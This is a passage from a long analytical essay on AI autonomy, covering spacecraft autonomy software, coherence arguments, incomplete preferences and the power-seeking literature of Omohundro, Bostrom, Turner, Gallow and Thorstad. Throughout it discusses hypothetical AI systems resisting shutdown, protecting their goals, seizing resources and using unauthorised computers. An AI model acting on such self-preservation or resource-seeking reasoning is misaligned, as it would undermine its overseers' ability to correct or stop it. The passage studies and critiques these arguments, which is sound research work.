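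An agent's commitment to a plan is also weak evidence of where its goals come from. Rao and Georgeff note that an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires, and can choose only what to do with its intentions. In their design, an agent can stick stubbornly to a plan without any control over the plan's purpose.

### Bold and cautious agents

Experiments can partly settle how often an agent should reconsider its plans. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot and an unpredictable environment, both of which an experimenter could adjust. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version in which an agent scores by reaching holes on a grid before they disappear. It compared bold agents, which finish a plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity.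 Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose every hole is 10 steps away, and each step and each decision about where to go takes one unit of time. A bold agent decides once and then walks, which takes 11 units, while a cautious agent decides before every step, which takes 20. Suppose also that on some trips the hole disappears after the first step. The bold agent still walks the other nine steps, but the cautious agent notices at its next decision and has lost only two units. The table gives the average time each agent needs per hole reached.

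| Policy | Holes never disappear | Holes disappear on half of trips | Holes disappear on nine trips in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 11 | 22 | 110 |
| Cautious | 20 | 22 | 38 |
| Reconsiders only when the hole disappears | 11 | 13 | 29 |

With these figures, boldness helps as long as holes disappear on fewer than half of the trips. The policy in the last row is at least as good as the others in every case, but only because the example assumes that noticing a missing hole takes no effort. When Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent can strike a balance between too much reconsideration and too little, they similarly assume that it can detect significant changes instantly.

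The experiment matters to the argument about autonomy because it gives developers a practical reason to build agents that stick to their plans. In a stable environment, an agent that rarely stops to reconsider gets more done. But it will probably also be slower to detect that its owner has changed their mind, unless its designers let the owner's instructions interrupt it.

### Volcanoes that nobody put on the list

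The Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for parts of a single week. A later program, the Autonomous Sciencecraft, began operating on the satellite Earth Observing-1 in 2003, according to JPL. *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2007) reports that the program was still flying four years later.

It also appeared to find goals of its own. Scientists sent up a list of places to observe, such as Mount Etna, and a planning program scheduled the pictures. Other software on board searched each picture for signs of activity, such as fresh lava or flooding. If it found any, it passed a new observation goal to the planning program, which changed the schedule. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2004) report that this happened without any interaction with the ground. In one case, the software detected heat from the lava lake on Mount Erebus in Antarctica and set the camera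 to take more pictures. SpaceNews described this as an observation the software made "on its own".

Nobody had asked for those additional pictures of Erebus, but the designers had decided what kinds of heat or change would count as interesting, and that the satellite should look again when it found them. The software determined where and when to look. These goals were therefore delegated, like the robot nursemaid's goal of moving Anna. A second look at Erebus was also an instance of the task that the designers had given the satellite, rather than a means to some other task, so it was not an unassigned subgoal.

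The software would have created an unassigned subgoal if, for example, it had begun deleting other scientists' pictures to keep memory free for the next eruption, without any rule providing for this. Nobody reports such behavior. The Remote Agent's decision to turn the spacecraft towards an asteroid is much less striking but comes closer, because the planner-scheduler worked out for itself that it needed a turn to carry out an assigned task. Still, the designers had put the link between turning and taking pictures into the model, so the only surprise was when the spacecraft turned and in which direction.

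### How good a counterexample?

Neither the Remote Agent nor the Autonomous Sciencecraft pursued a final goal that nobody had assigned. This is good evidence against the claim that the three capabilities are enough by themselves to produce self-direction in any system that has them. The Remote Agent had all three, though it never ran for longer than about a day at a time. The Autonomous Sciencecraft ran for years, scheduled many observations and selected the most valuable, because it could send only a limited amount of data to Earth. Its self-assessment was narrower, since it mostly evaluated pictures and the execution of its plans.

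A single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could disable the Remote Agent, whereas step 4 of the argument would predict that it was hard to redirect. Nayak and colleagues write that this helped convince the project team that controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft. Bernard and colleagues deny that the Remote Agent's autonomous behaviour differed in kind from conventional fault protection or attitude control, which also act on current conditions without waiting for an operator.

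A defender of the argument can reply that nothing else was possible, because the planner-scheduler could build plans only from the actions in its model. These concerned things like the camera, the engine, the spacecraft's heading and its power supply. The model included a little of the Remote Agent's own operation, because the planner-scheduler had to reserve time for its next round of planning. But it contained no controllers who might change their minds, and no action that would block a command to stop. The software could not represent a plan to stay switched on, so it could not have adopted that subgoal, however well it ranked its tasks and checked its progress.

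The planner-scheduler itself scheduled some of the scripts that set off the simulated failures, which supports this reply. A system that understood what those scripts did might have had a reason to leave them out, since they would disrupt its other tasks. The Remote Agent treated them only as activities to schedule.

The reply is convincing about these two programs, but it changes the argument by adding two conditions that step 3 doesn't include, a broad model of the world and a wide choice of actions. The Remote Agent's methods were general in the same sense as those of GPS, since another mission could reuse them with a new model, and they remained harmless because the model was narrow. Omohundro's chess machine raises the question of whether a richer model would be enough to produce other subgoals.

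The software was narrow but still not fully predictable. Bernard and colleagues warn that the model needed careful thought, because interactions between its parts could lead the planner-scheduler to harmful behaviour that nobody had anticipated. Testing could not cover every case. Late tests of the final model indicated that the planner-scheduler would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of possible starting times, so the team prepared procedures in case this happened in flight.

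## A scheduler with circular priorities: whether ranking tasks creates a single goal

People set the Remote Agent's priorities. A problem solver that works out its own may rank its tasks inconsistently, which can waste effort. Some writers on AI risk argue that a competent system will remove such inconsistencies and end up acting as if it had a single goal. If they are right, step 2 of the argument depends mostly on task trade-off, because it would make a system's behaviour consistent almost by itself.

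Suppose a scheduler has three tasks and an hour of computing time. It ranks task B above A, C above B and A above C, and it will use a minute of its hour to switch to a higher-ranked task. It starts on A with 60 minutes left, then switches to B with 59, to C with 58 and back to A with 57. It has lost three minutes and is back where it started, although each switch took it to a task it ranked higher. If nothing stops it, it will spend the whole hour switching and do no work.

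A sensible-looking rule can produce circular priorities. For example, a scheduler might compare tasks two at a time on three criteria and prefer the one that wins on at least two.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest deadline | C | B | A |
| Value to the firm | B | A | C |
| Least work remaining | A | C | B |

B beats A on deadline and value, C beats B on deadline and remaining work, and A beats C on value and remaining work. Self-assessment might let the scheduler detect that it had returned to A with less time left, but it would still need a way to decide which task to stay on. One solution is to give 3 points for best, 2 for middle and 1 for worst on each criterion, and to count the deadline twice. C then gets 9 points, B gets 8 and A gets 7. This removes the circle, but it also gives the scheduler a single number to maximise.

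### From wasted minutes to a utility function

Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this. Their premise is that a competent agent avoids pointless losses, and their conclusion is that it acts as if it maximised one utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of an uncertain option is the sum of these numbers for its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. For example, an 80 percent chance of finishing a job worth 10 points, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 8.

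The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | In plain words | A scheduler that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly equal | It cannot rank the grant draft against the database move, and does not find them equal either |
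| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | It prefers B to A, C to B and A to C |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options does not change which is better | It prefers B to A, but not a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is likely enough | It refuses any risk to the website, however small, to get the draft finished |

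The coherence argument adds two premises. First, an agent that breaks the axioms will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Second, a sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies. Such an AI would therefore act as if it maximised expected utility, whether or not its code contains a utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), traces the claim about dominated strategies to a 2007 paper by Omohundro. Writers who accept the argument often add that such an AI would seek resources and resist being shut down.

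If the coherence argument is right, the assistant's five jobs amount to one goal. That would make the assistant less autonomous by Covrigaru and Lindsay's criteria, which require several top-level goals. The same change would make people who worry about AI risk more concerned.

### Shah's objection: every behaviour fits

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objects that one can describe any behaviour, including the circular scheduler's, as maximising some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of switches the scheduler makes during the hour and 0 to every other way the hour could go. The scheduler then gets the highest possible score, and none of its minutes count as wasted, because the function rewards the switching. A similar function exists for a robot that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* breaks Shah's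 reasoning into two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that fitting a utility function isn't enough to make a system goal-directed.

The function can predict behaviour only if we limit what it is about. Going round the circle is a loss if only the finished work and the remaining minutes count, but it may not be if the route counts too. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a trip to Paris and back. The traveller pays for two journeys and ends up at home. This looks like a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone poorer with nothing to show for it, but the traveller has had a trip to Paris.

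In a comment on Thornley's post, Shah writes that there are plausible arguments for expecting advanced AI to be goal-directed, but that they do not rest on coherence.

The comment on Shah's argument accepts that it is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace similarly argues that coherence exerts a force towards goal-directedness, by which she means consistently acting to make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Training is one plausible source of this force. If developers score the scheduler by how many tasks it completes in an hour, the circular version gets zero and a version that stays on one task may do better, so many rounds of training would probably remove the circle. This depends on the developers' choice of score, because training would preserve the circle if they scored the scheduler by how many times it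 switches tasks.

### Thornley's objection: options an agent cannot compare

Thornley denies that any theorem supports the premise about dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with expected utility but doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs about probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

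Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Karni and Vierø quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who had doubts about it too and wrote that it may be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two alternatives they prefer nor call them equally desirable. Mandler (2025) writes in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* that this can happen when someone considers several utility functions reasonable and those functions rank the alternatives differently.

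In Thornley's example, an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, the agent may still prefer neither. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar.

A gap in the agent's preferences seems to make it easy to exploit. Suppose it owns the egg and someone offers the album in exchange. It may accept, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It may then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back, since it doesn't prefer keeping the album and the dollar. The two trades leave it with the same egg and one dollar less.

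Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

He also proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can take its later choices into account when it makes earlier ones. Suppose the agent has turned down X to choose between Y and Z, and the rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X. The rule forces the agent to act against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept X.

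The scheduler can use the rule too. Suppose it now prefers one task to another only if the first beats the second on all three criteria. No task in the table beats another on all three, so the scheduler has a gap between every pair. If it can switch to B, then C, then A, it may go from A with 60 minutes to B with 59 and then C with 58. But it will not return to A with 57 minutes, because it has already turned down A with 60. It loses at most two minutes and still has no common scale for its tasks. In the five-job argument, memory is a source of consistency. Here, remembering what it turned down helps the scheduler avoid sure losses without a single goal.

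The circular scheduler therefore supports a weaker conclusion than people draw from it. In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, Shah offered a short theorem that an agent's preferences contain no circle if it has a price for every possible switch and nobody can use it as a money pump. Thornley accepted this but replied that an agent can avoid circles without having a utility function. Shah had already pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch.

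### Whether training would close the gaps

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, once defended incomplete preferences, comparing a system that has them to a committee in which every member has a veto. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents* he and David Lorell argue that such a committee can do better by completing its preferences.

They imagine choosing a pizza together. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. These vetoes block a route from mushroom to pepperoni that would have pleased both. Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on trading mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on trading anchovy for pepperoni. Together they now rank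 pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single person might.

This could be a bad deal for David if offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore make each concession take effect at random, with probabilities that keep the expected amount of anchovy the same. In an invented example, 100 evenings without a contract would bring 40 mushroom pizzas, 20 anchovy and 40 pepperoni. With the contract, they might bring 30 mushroom, 20 anchovy and 50 pepperoni, which both would prefer.

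Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or training could complete an AI system's preferences in advance, without the system having to negotiate with itself. They call their argument a sketch and acknowledge, for example, that it may need changes if the system's members disagree about which offers are likely.

Thornley replied in a comment on the post that an agent doesn't need a contract if it looks ahead. It can reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every member's standards and better by at least one member's, and choose arbitrarily among the rest. It would then accept anchovy to get pepperoni. Wentworth answered that this works only if the agent knows which trades are coming, and that someone holding a mushroom pizza usually doesn't. The five-job assistant would often be in the same position, because it can't know in January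 which supplier will make an offer in March.

Thornley concedes that training may make complete preferences hard to avoid, and that an agent may have no reason to preserve the gaps in its preferences, since filling one need not lead it to act against its current preferences. He hopes designers can use these gaps to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down, so closing them in training could undermine that plan. Neither post reports an experiment, and the strength of the pressure towards complete preferences is unknown. It is probably greatest when developers train a system on a single score, because any two results can then be compared by score.

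### Ranking jobs and ranking states of the world

Even a complete and consistent ranking does not necessarily make a system pursue a goal in the world. Suppose the scheduler has an hour and its three tasks need 30, 40 and 50 minutes, so it can finish only one. A budget scheduler ranks the ways to divide the hour by the value of the work they complete. An outcome scheduler ranks all the ways the day could go, also by the value of the completed work. Normally both pick the most valuable task and finish it.

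Now suppose a second computer becomes available that nobody has authorised the scheduler to use. For the outcome scheduler, a day with 120 minutes of computing time is better than a day with 60, because it could finish all three tasks. The budget scheduler doesn't compare such days, because its ranking covers only ways to divide the hour it has. Both rankings can satisfy all four axioms, so coherence doesn't explain the difference. (Omohundro used his chess machine to work out what else a system like the outcome scheduler would seek.)

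The Remote Agent resembled the budget scheduler because its planner could choose only among activities in its model. An assistant built on a language model is harder to classify. An instruction to keep the website running specifies an outcome, and the assistant may know many ways to achieve it that its owner never considered. Whether it treats its computing budget as fixed probably depends more on its training and permissions than on how consistently it ranks its jobs.

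### Muraven's competing goals

Mark Muraven, a psychologist at the University at Albany, argues in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) that an AI system should have many conflicting top-level goals. He points out that people rarely pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else, unlike the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips without limit. He thinks autonomy emerges when conflicting goals interact, so he agrees that managing several goals can make a system autonomous, but he expects the conflict to make it safer.

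In the design Muraven (2017) describes in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, the agent selects one goal and suppresses the others. The choice depends mainly on how valuable each goal is and how likely the agent is to achieve it. The agent can switch goals when it satisfies the current one, runs into an obstacle, notices a cue that makes another goal more pressing, or becomes fatigued. Fatigue here means that the agent gets worse at suppressing its other goals the longer it does so. It eventually turns to something else even if the current work is pleasant and going well. Muraven also argues that one badly described goal does less damage when there are many others.

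Muraven admits that such a system would be easily distracted, prone to giving up and perhaps less efficient. Progress on one goal can also set back another. The system may then move its resources to the second goal and undo its progress on the first, so it seems to balance the two but only wastes effort. The circular scheduler has much the same problem. Muraven bases his argument on research about people, and he does not report building such a system.

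A small calculation shows that having several goals doesn't guarantee restraint. Suppose the assistant divides 60 minutes between the website and the grant draft, and each minute is worth 3 points on the website and 2 on the draft. It maximises the total by giving all 60 minutes to the website. Suppose instead that the total is

3√w + 2√d

where *w* and *d* are the minutes it spends on the website and the draft. Each additional minute on a job is now worth less than the one before, and the best division is about 42 minutes for the website and 18 for the draft. The assistant maximises one weighted objective in both cases. It divides its time in the second only because of the diminishing returns. And in both cases it would get a higher total from 120 minutes, so neither objective gives it a reason to leave a spare computer alone.

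Fatigue limits how long the assistant works on one task at a time, but not how much it does in total. A paperclip maximiser that lost interest after eight hours and returned the next morning would make paperclips at about a third of the usual rate, but there would still be no upper limit on the total.

A competing goal restrains an excess only if it conflicts with that particular excess. Thorstad (2026) makes a related point about self-preservation in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have several final goals, possibly including respect for what people prefer. Staying in operation might serve one of them, but we can't conclude that it would serve the whole set without knowing what the goals are and how much weight each has. This weakens the claim that advanced AI would resist shutdown, but it also means that having many goals is no protection if none of them opposes resistance.

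The weights matter because a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty. If the assistant loses 100 points for exceeding its budget but gains 3 for every extra minute on the website, it comes out ahead after 34 minutes. Under strict priority, staying within the budget always comes first, and no number of extra minutes can make up for exceeding it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes this kind of ranking for shutdown instructions, so that no benefit could justify evading shutdown. Such a ranking breaks the continuity axiom and cannot be represented by an ordinary utility function. Strict priority can also be too rigid. Muraven warns that an AI with too strong an aversion to hurting people might be unable to give an injection.

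Muraven's brakes may also stop working over time. He recommends modelling the goals as independent agents within one decision-making body, which closely resembles Wentworth and Lorell's committee. If the goals can trade concessions, or if developers train the whole system on one score, the goals may merge into a single weighted objective. Fatigue looks especially vulnerable because it makes the system leave work that is going well, so training for output would favour versions that tire later. The brakes are more likely to last if the goals cannot bargain and training does not reward the system for overriding the brakes.

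Muraven describes his system as highly resistant to change and lists this as a strength, but it is also a further difficulty with the design. He expects that any attempt to change or remove a top-level goal after training would probably cause the system to fail catastrophically. The owner might still be able to cancel the search for a packaging supplier, but if the developers discovered that one of the top-level goals was wrong, they might have to train a new system.

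## Omohundro's chess machine: from a goal to subgoals nobody assigned

The outcome scheduler had a reason to use a second computer because more computing time would let it finish more tasks. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already taken this reasoning much further in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). His example is a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win. Omohundro argued that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety, even though nobody programmed it to do these things.

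The robot is a thought experiment, so it can show only what follows from certain assumptions. But if the reasoning is sound, it explains how consistently pursuing a task leads to subgoals nobody assigned, which is step 3 of the argument.

### Six drives from one goal

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless something specifically counteracts them. The table shows how each one follows from the aim of winning at chess. The last column, which is not part of his list, shows what the machine would need to act on each drive.

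| Drive | How it serves winning | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Improve itself | A deeper search finds better moves | Access to its own program |
| Act efficiently and consistently | Wasted effort costs games | A way to compare the costs of its actions |
| Protect its goal | If it also played checkers, it would play less chess | Knowledge that people can edit its goal |
| Keep its score accurate | A false entry in the record is not a win | A distinction between the record and the games |
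| Stay in operation | An unplugged machine plays no chess | Knowledge of the plug, and some way to guard it |
| Acquire resources | More computers allow a deeper search | Access to other computers, or to money |

The test for self-direction that worked for the five-job assistant was to cancel its jobs and see whether it kept guarding its notes. The third drive complicates this test, because the chess machine would resist the cancellation. The machine still isn't self-directed, since the goal it protects is the one its designer gave it.

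The drives have exceptions. A post on Omohundro's website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), describes a system that has become very poor and accepts payment to change its goals to promoting a marketer's products. By the same reasoning, a chess machine that could not pay for electricity might agree to play checkers on weekdays, because otherwise it could not play chess at all.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) simplified the argument for self-protection to an if-then statement: if your goal is to play good chess, and you don't play any when you are turned off, then you should try to stay on. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could understand this and explain it to friends.

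Ordinary chess programs, however, have no information about the plug and no way to guard it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within its search space, the set of options its designers let it consider. More computing power would help it find better moves, but no chess move unplugs or protects a computer. The objection holds for chess programs, as it did for the Remote Agent, but not for an assistant that can run commands on the computer it depends on.

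### Bostrom's general thesis

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument beyond any one goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain subgoals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both are true, we can predict something about an AI system's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

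"A wide range" leaves room for exceptions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving her own mind would only delay the milk. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also narrows the range, attributing the incentive to gain power to agents that are strategic and intelligent enough and that plan in suitable ways.

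Gallow's main objection to Bostrom's wording is that it moves from what would be useful for an agent to have to what the agent is likely to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed and what else it could do. Omohundro's argument has the same gap. The chess machine has a reason to stay on, but it could end up playing less chess if it resisted being switched off.

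### One end state against three

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replace "a wide range of goals" with something that can be counted. They model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the agent as much reward as possible.

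Suppose a machine stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, in which the machine is permanently off. The right path leads to a room from which the machine can choose any of three other end states. Someone randomly assigns the rewards 10, 7, 4 and 1 to the four end states. Of the 24 possible assignments, 6 put the 10 on the left and 18 put it on the right, so an optimal machine rewarded only for its end state goes right in three-quarters of them. The same is true for any four rewards as long as one is higher than the rest.

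The general theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. It compares two sets of final conditions that such an agent could reach, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller with the states relabelled. Under certain conditions on how the sets overlap, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so most reward functions in these models favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is usually optimal even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's normal score.

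Turner and colleagues also define power as an agent's average ability to achieve different goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. The room with three end states has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

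The three-in-four figure is not the probability that a real machine will resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so rewards aren't assigned to states at random. Their proofs also assume a finite, fully observable environment and an agent with a perfect policy. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

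Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later removed the requirement of perfection, showing in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that similar tendencies appear in many decision procedures whose target someone can change by adjusting a parameter. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to trained systems on the condition that they actually optimise the reward function used in training. Whether they do is an empirical question.

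### Ten open tasks

The chess machine has a single standing goal. It doesn't need to trade off tasks or run several at once to have a reason to stay on, so that reason cannot come from the three capabilities. But they can affect how often the reason arises and how much the system would give up to stay on.

How the five-job assistant weighs its tasks against each other affects how much it would give up to prevent a shutdown. It might spend an hour preventing one if it judged that this would protect the website more than it would harm the grant draft. It might also accept the shutdown if it gave enough weight to cooperating with its owner.

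Concurrent tasks affect how often there is something to lose. As an illustration, suppose an assistant has ten independent tasks and each is open 20 percent of the time, in the sense that stopping then would harm it. The chance that at least one is open at a given moment is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent.

| Independent tasks | Chance that stopping would harm at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
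| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

With one task, the owner could switch the assistant off without harm 80 percent of the time. With ten, the owner could rarely do so. However, this assumes the tasks are independent. If all ten opened and closed together, stopping would do harm only 20 percent of the time. A single homeostatic task, such as keeping a website running, could raise that to 100 percent.

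The calculation also treats every harm alike. If the assistant can save its work and resume the next day, a shutdown may delay ten tasks without ruining any of them. A system with more tasks will more often have some reason to continue, but the number of tasks doesn't show whether that reason is strong enough to justify resistance.

### The machine that keeps counting

Self-assessment doesn't guarantee that a system will stop, even when its goal has a clear end point. In an example from Bostrom's book, a machine has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips, and it makes them. But its only evidence comes from its sensors and memory, so it never becomes completely certain that it has counted correctly. It keeps counting and inspecting the paperclips, and may eventually build more computers to look for errors in its own reasoning.

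Bostrom's machine keeps checking because it loses nothing by doing so. The following invented figures show what would happen if it did lose something. Success is worth 100 points, and the first count has a 1 percent chance of error. Each recount finds and corrects 90 percent of any remaining errors.

| Recount | Chance of an error beforehand | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.9 |
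| Second | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.01% | 0.009 |
| Fourth | 0.001% | 0.0009 |

If recounts carry no penalty, each one is worth making and the machine never stops. If each carries a penalty of 0.01 points, the machine makes two and stops, because the third would gain only 0.009. Cutting the penalty to a hundredth of that adds just two more recounts. An endless series of recounts would gain no more than 1 point in total, so a small penalty is enough to end it.

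But the cost has to count in the machine's own scoring. Electricity costs the owner money, but a machine that values only having the right number of paperclips has no reason to save electricity. Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so any assumption about an agent's costs is also an assumption about its desires. For the five-job assistant, the cost of rechecking the customer records is the time it loses for other jobs, such as the grant draft. Task trade-off and concurrent tasks would then restrain its self-assessment, at least until it found a way to get more time.

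Bostrom also considers satisficing, one of Simon's four ways for a goal to end. Suppose the machine accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of producing the million paperclips. Running the factory for a month and counting the paperclips once might have a 97 percent chance. Seizing every factory in the region and counting for a century might have a 99.99 percent chance. Both plans meet the threshold, and the rule gives the machine no reason to choose the modest one. Bostrom worries that the first acceptable plan an AI thinks of may not be the one that seems natural to a person.

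The satisficing rule limits how good the result has to be, but not how much the machine may do to get it. A designer could also require the machine to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. This would rule out seizing the factories, as long as the measure of resources included other people's factories.

### What random goals predict

Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold even if we know nothing about an agent's goals, so Gallow tests it by drawing Sia's desires at random. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other.

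This is consistent with the example of the fork, where the right path wins three times in four, because the machine there gets to choose again in the room and can pick the best of the three end states. If a random device chose among them instead, the right path would be worth the average of its three rewards. When all four rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, this average is as likely to be below the reward on the left as above it, so the right path loses its advantage.

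Gallow finds biases towards choices that allow more choices later, towards preserving one's desires, and towards acts that leave less to chance. The last bias can be quite weak. In one example with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 percent. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources. Survival may even leave more to chance, because a highly novel and disruptive agent would make the future harder to predict.

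These biases can also conflict. Gaining power early opens up more plans, but each tends to be less predictable. When a commenter on his draft raised a specific case, Gallow replied that he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

The bias towards preserving desires would support Omohundro's third drive, but others also dispute this part of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A reader quoted on LessWrong objects that AI systems may evaluate the whole future by their present values, and that developers will probably build such systems because people are roughly like this too. The chess machine evaluates the future this way when it rejects checkers because it would then play less chess.

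Gallow's results therefore weaken the claim that agents with *unknown* goals will seek resources. They weaken Omohundro's original example much less, because we know the chess machine's goal is to win games, and it can't win any while switched off, no matter how many other states it could be in.

### Thorstad's bank robbery and Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis into three claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that warnings of catastrophe depend on the strongest claim, and that its leading defences don't establish it. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't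 rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

His most direct challenge to the power-seeking theorem is to replace the single off state with a place called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move among many harmless states, such as one where it counts sheep. Suppose the left branch of the fork now leads to five end states in Dreamland, while the right branch still leads to three. The best of the eight is on the left in 5 cases out of 8, so most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, which is in effect a shutdown.

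A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers could solve the problem by adding Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but points out that it abandons the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

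He also denies that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us much about how it is likely to behave. He values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him prefer robbery, and if blackmail and murder were also options, most rearrangements would make him prefer a crime. This doesn't show that he could easily have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI system's values at random either.

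This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but it is less reassuring if a system's training doesn't reliably predict its goals. Thorstad grants that training can produce unintended goals, as when an agent that was meant to open chests learned to collect keys instead, but he doubts that such errors will become catastrophic in systems that understand morality well. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer quickly, and it refused. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do during days of work with real tools. The conduct of OpenAI's agents in the 2026 Hugging Face incident is a better test.

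### Tarsney's partial defence

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney agrees that the argument for convergence had lacked a satisfactory general form, and he tries to supply one. His agents maximise expected utility in decision trees, which show the choices and chance events that lead to each final outcome. An agent's power depends on the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

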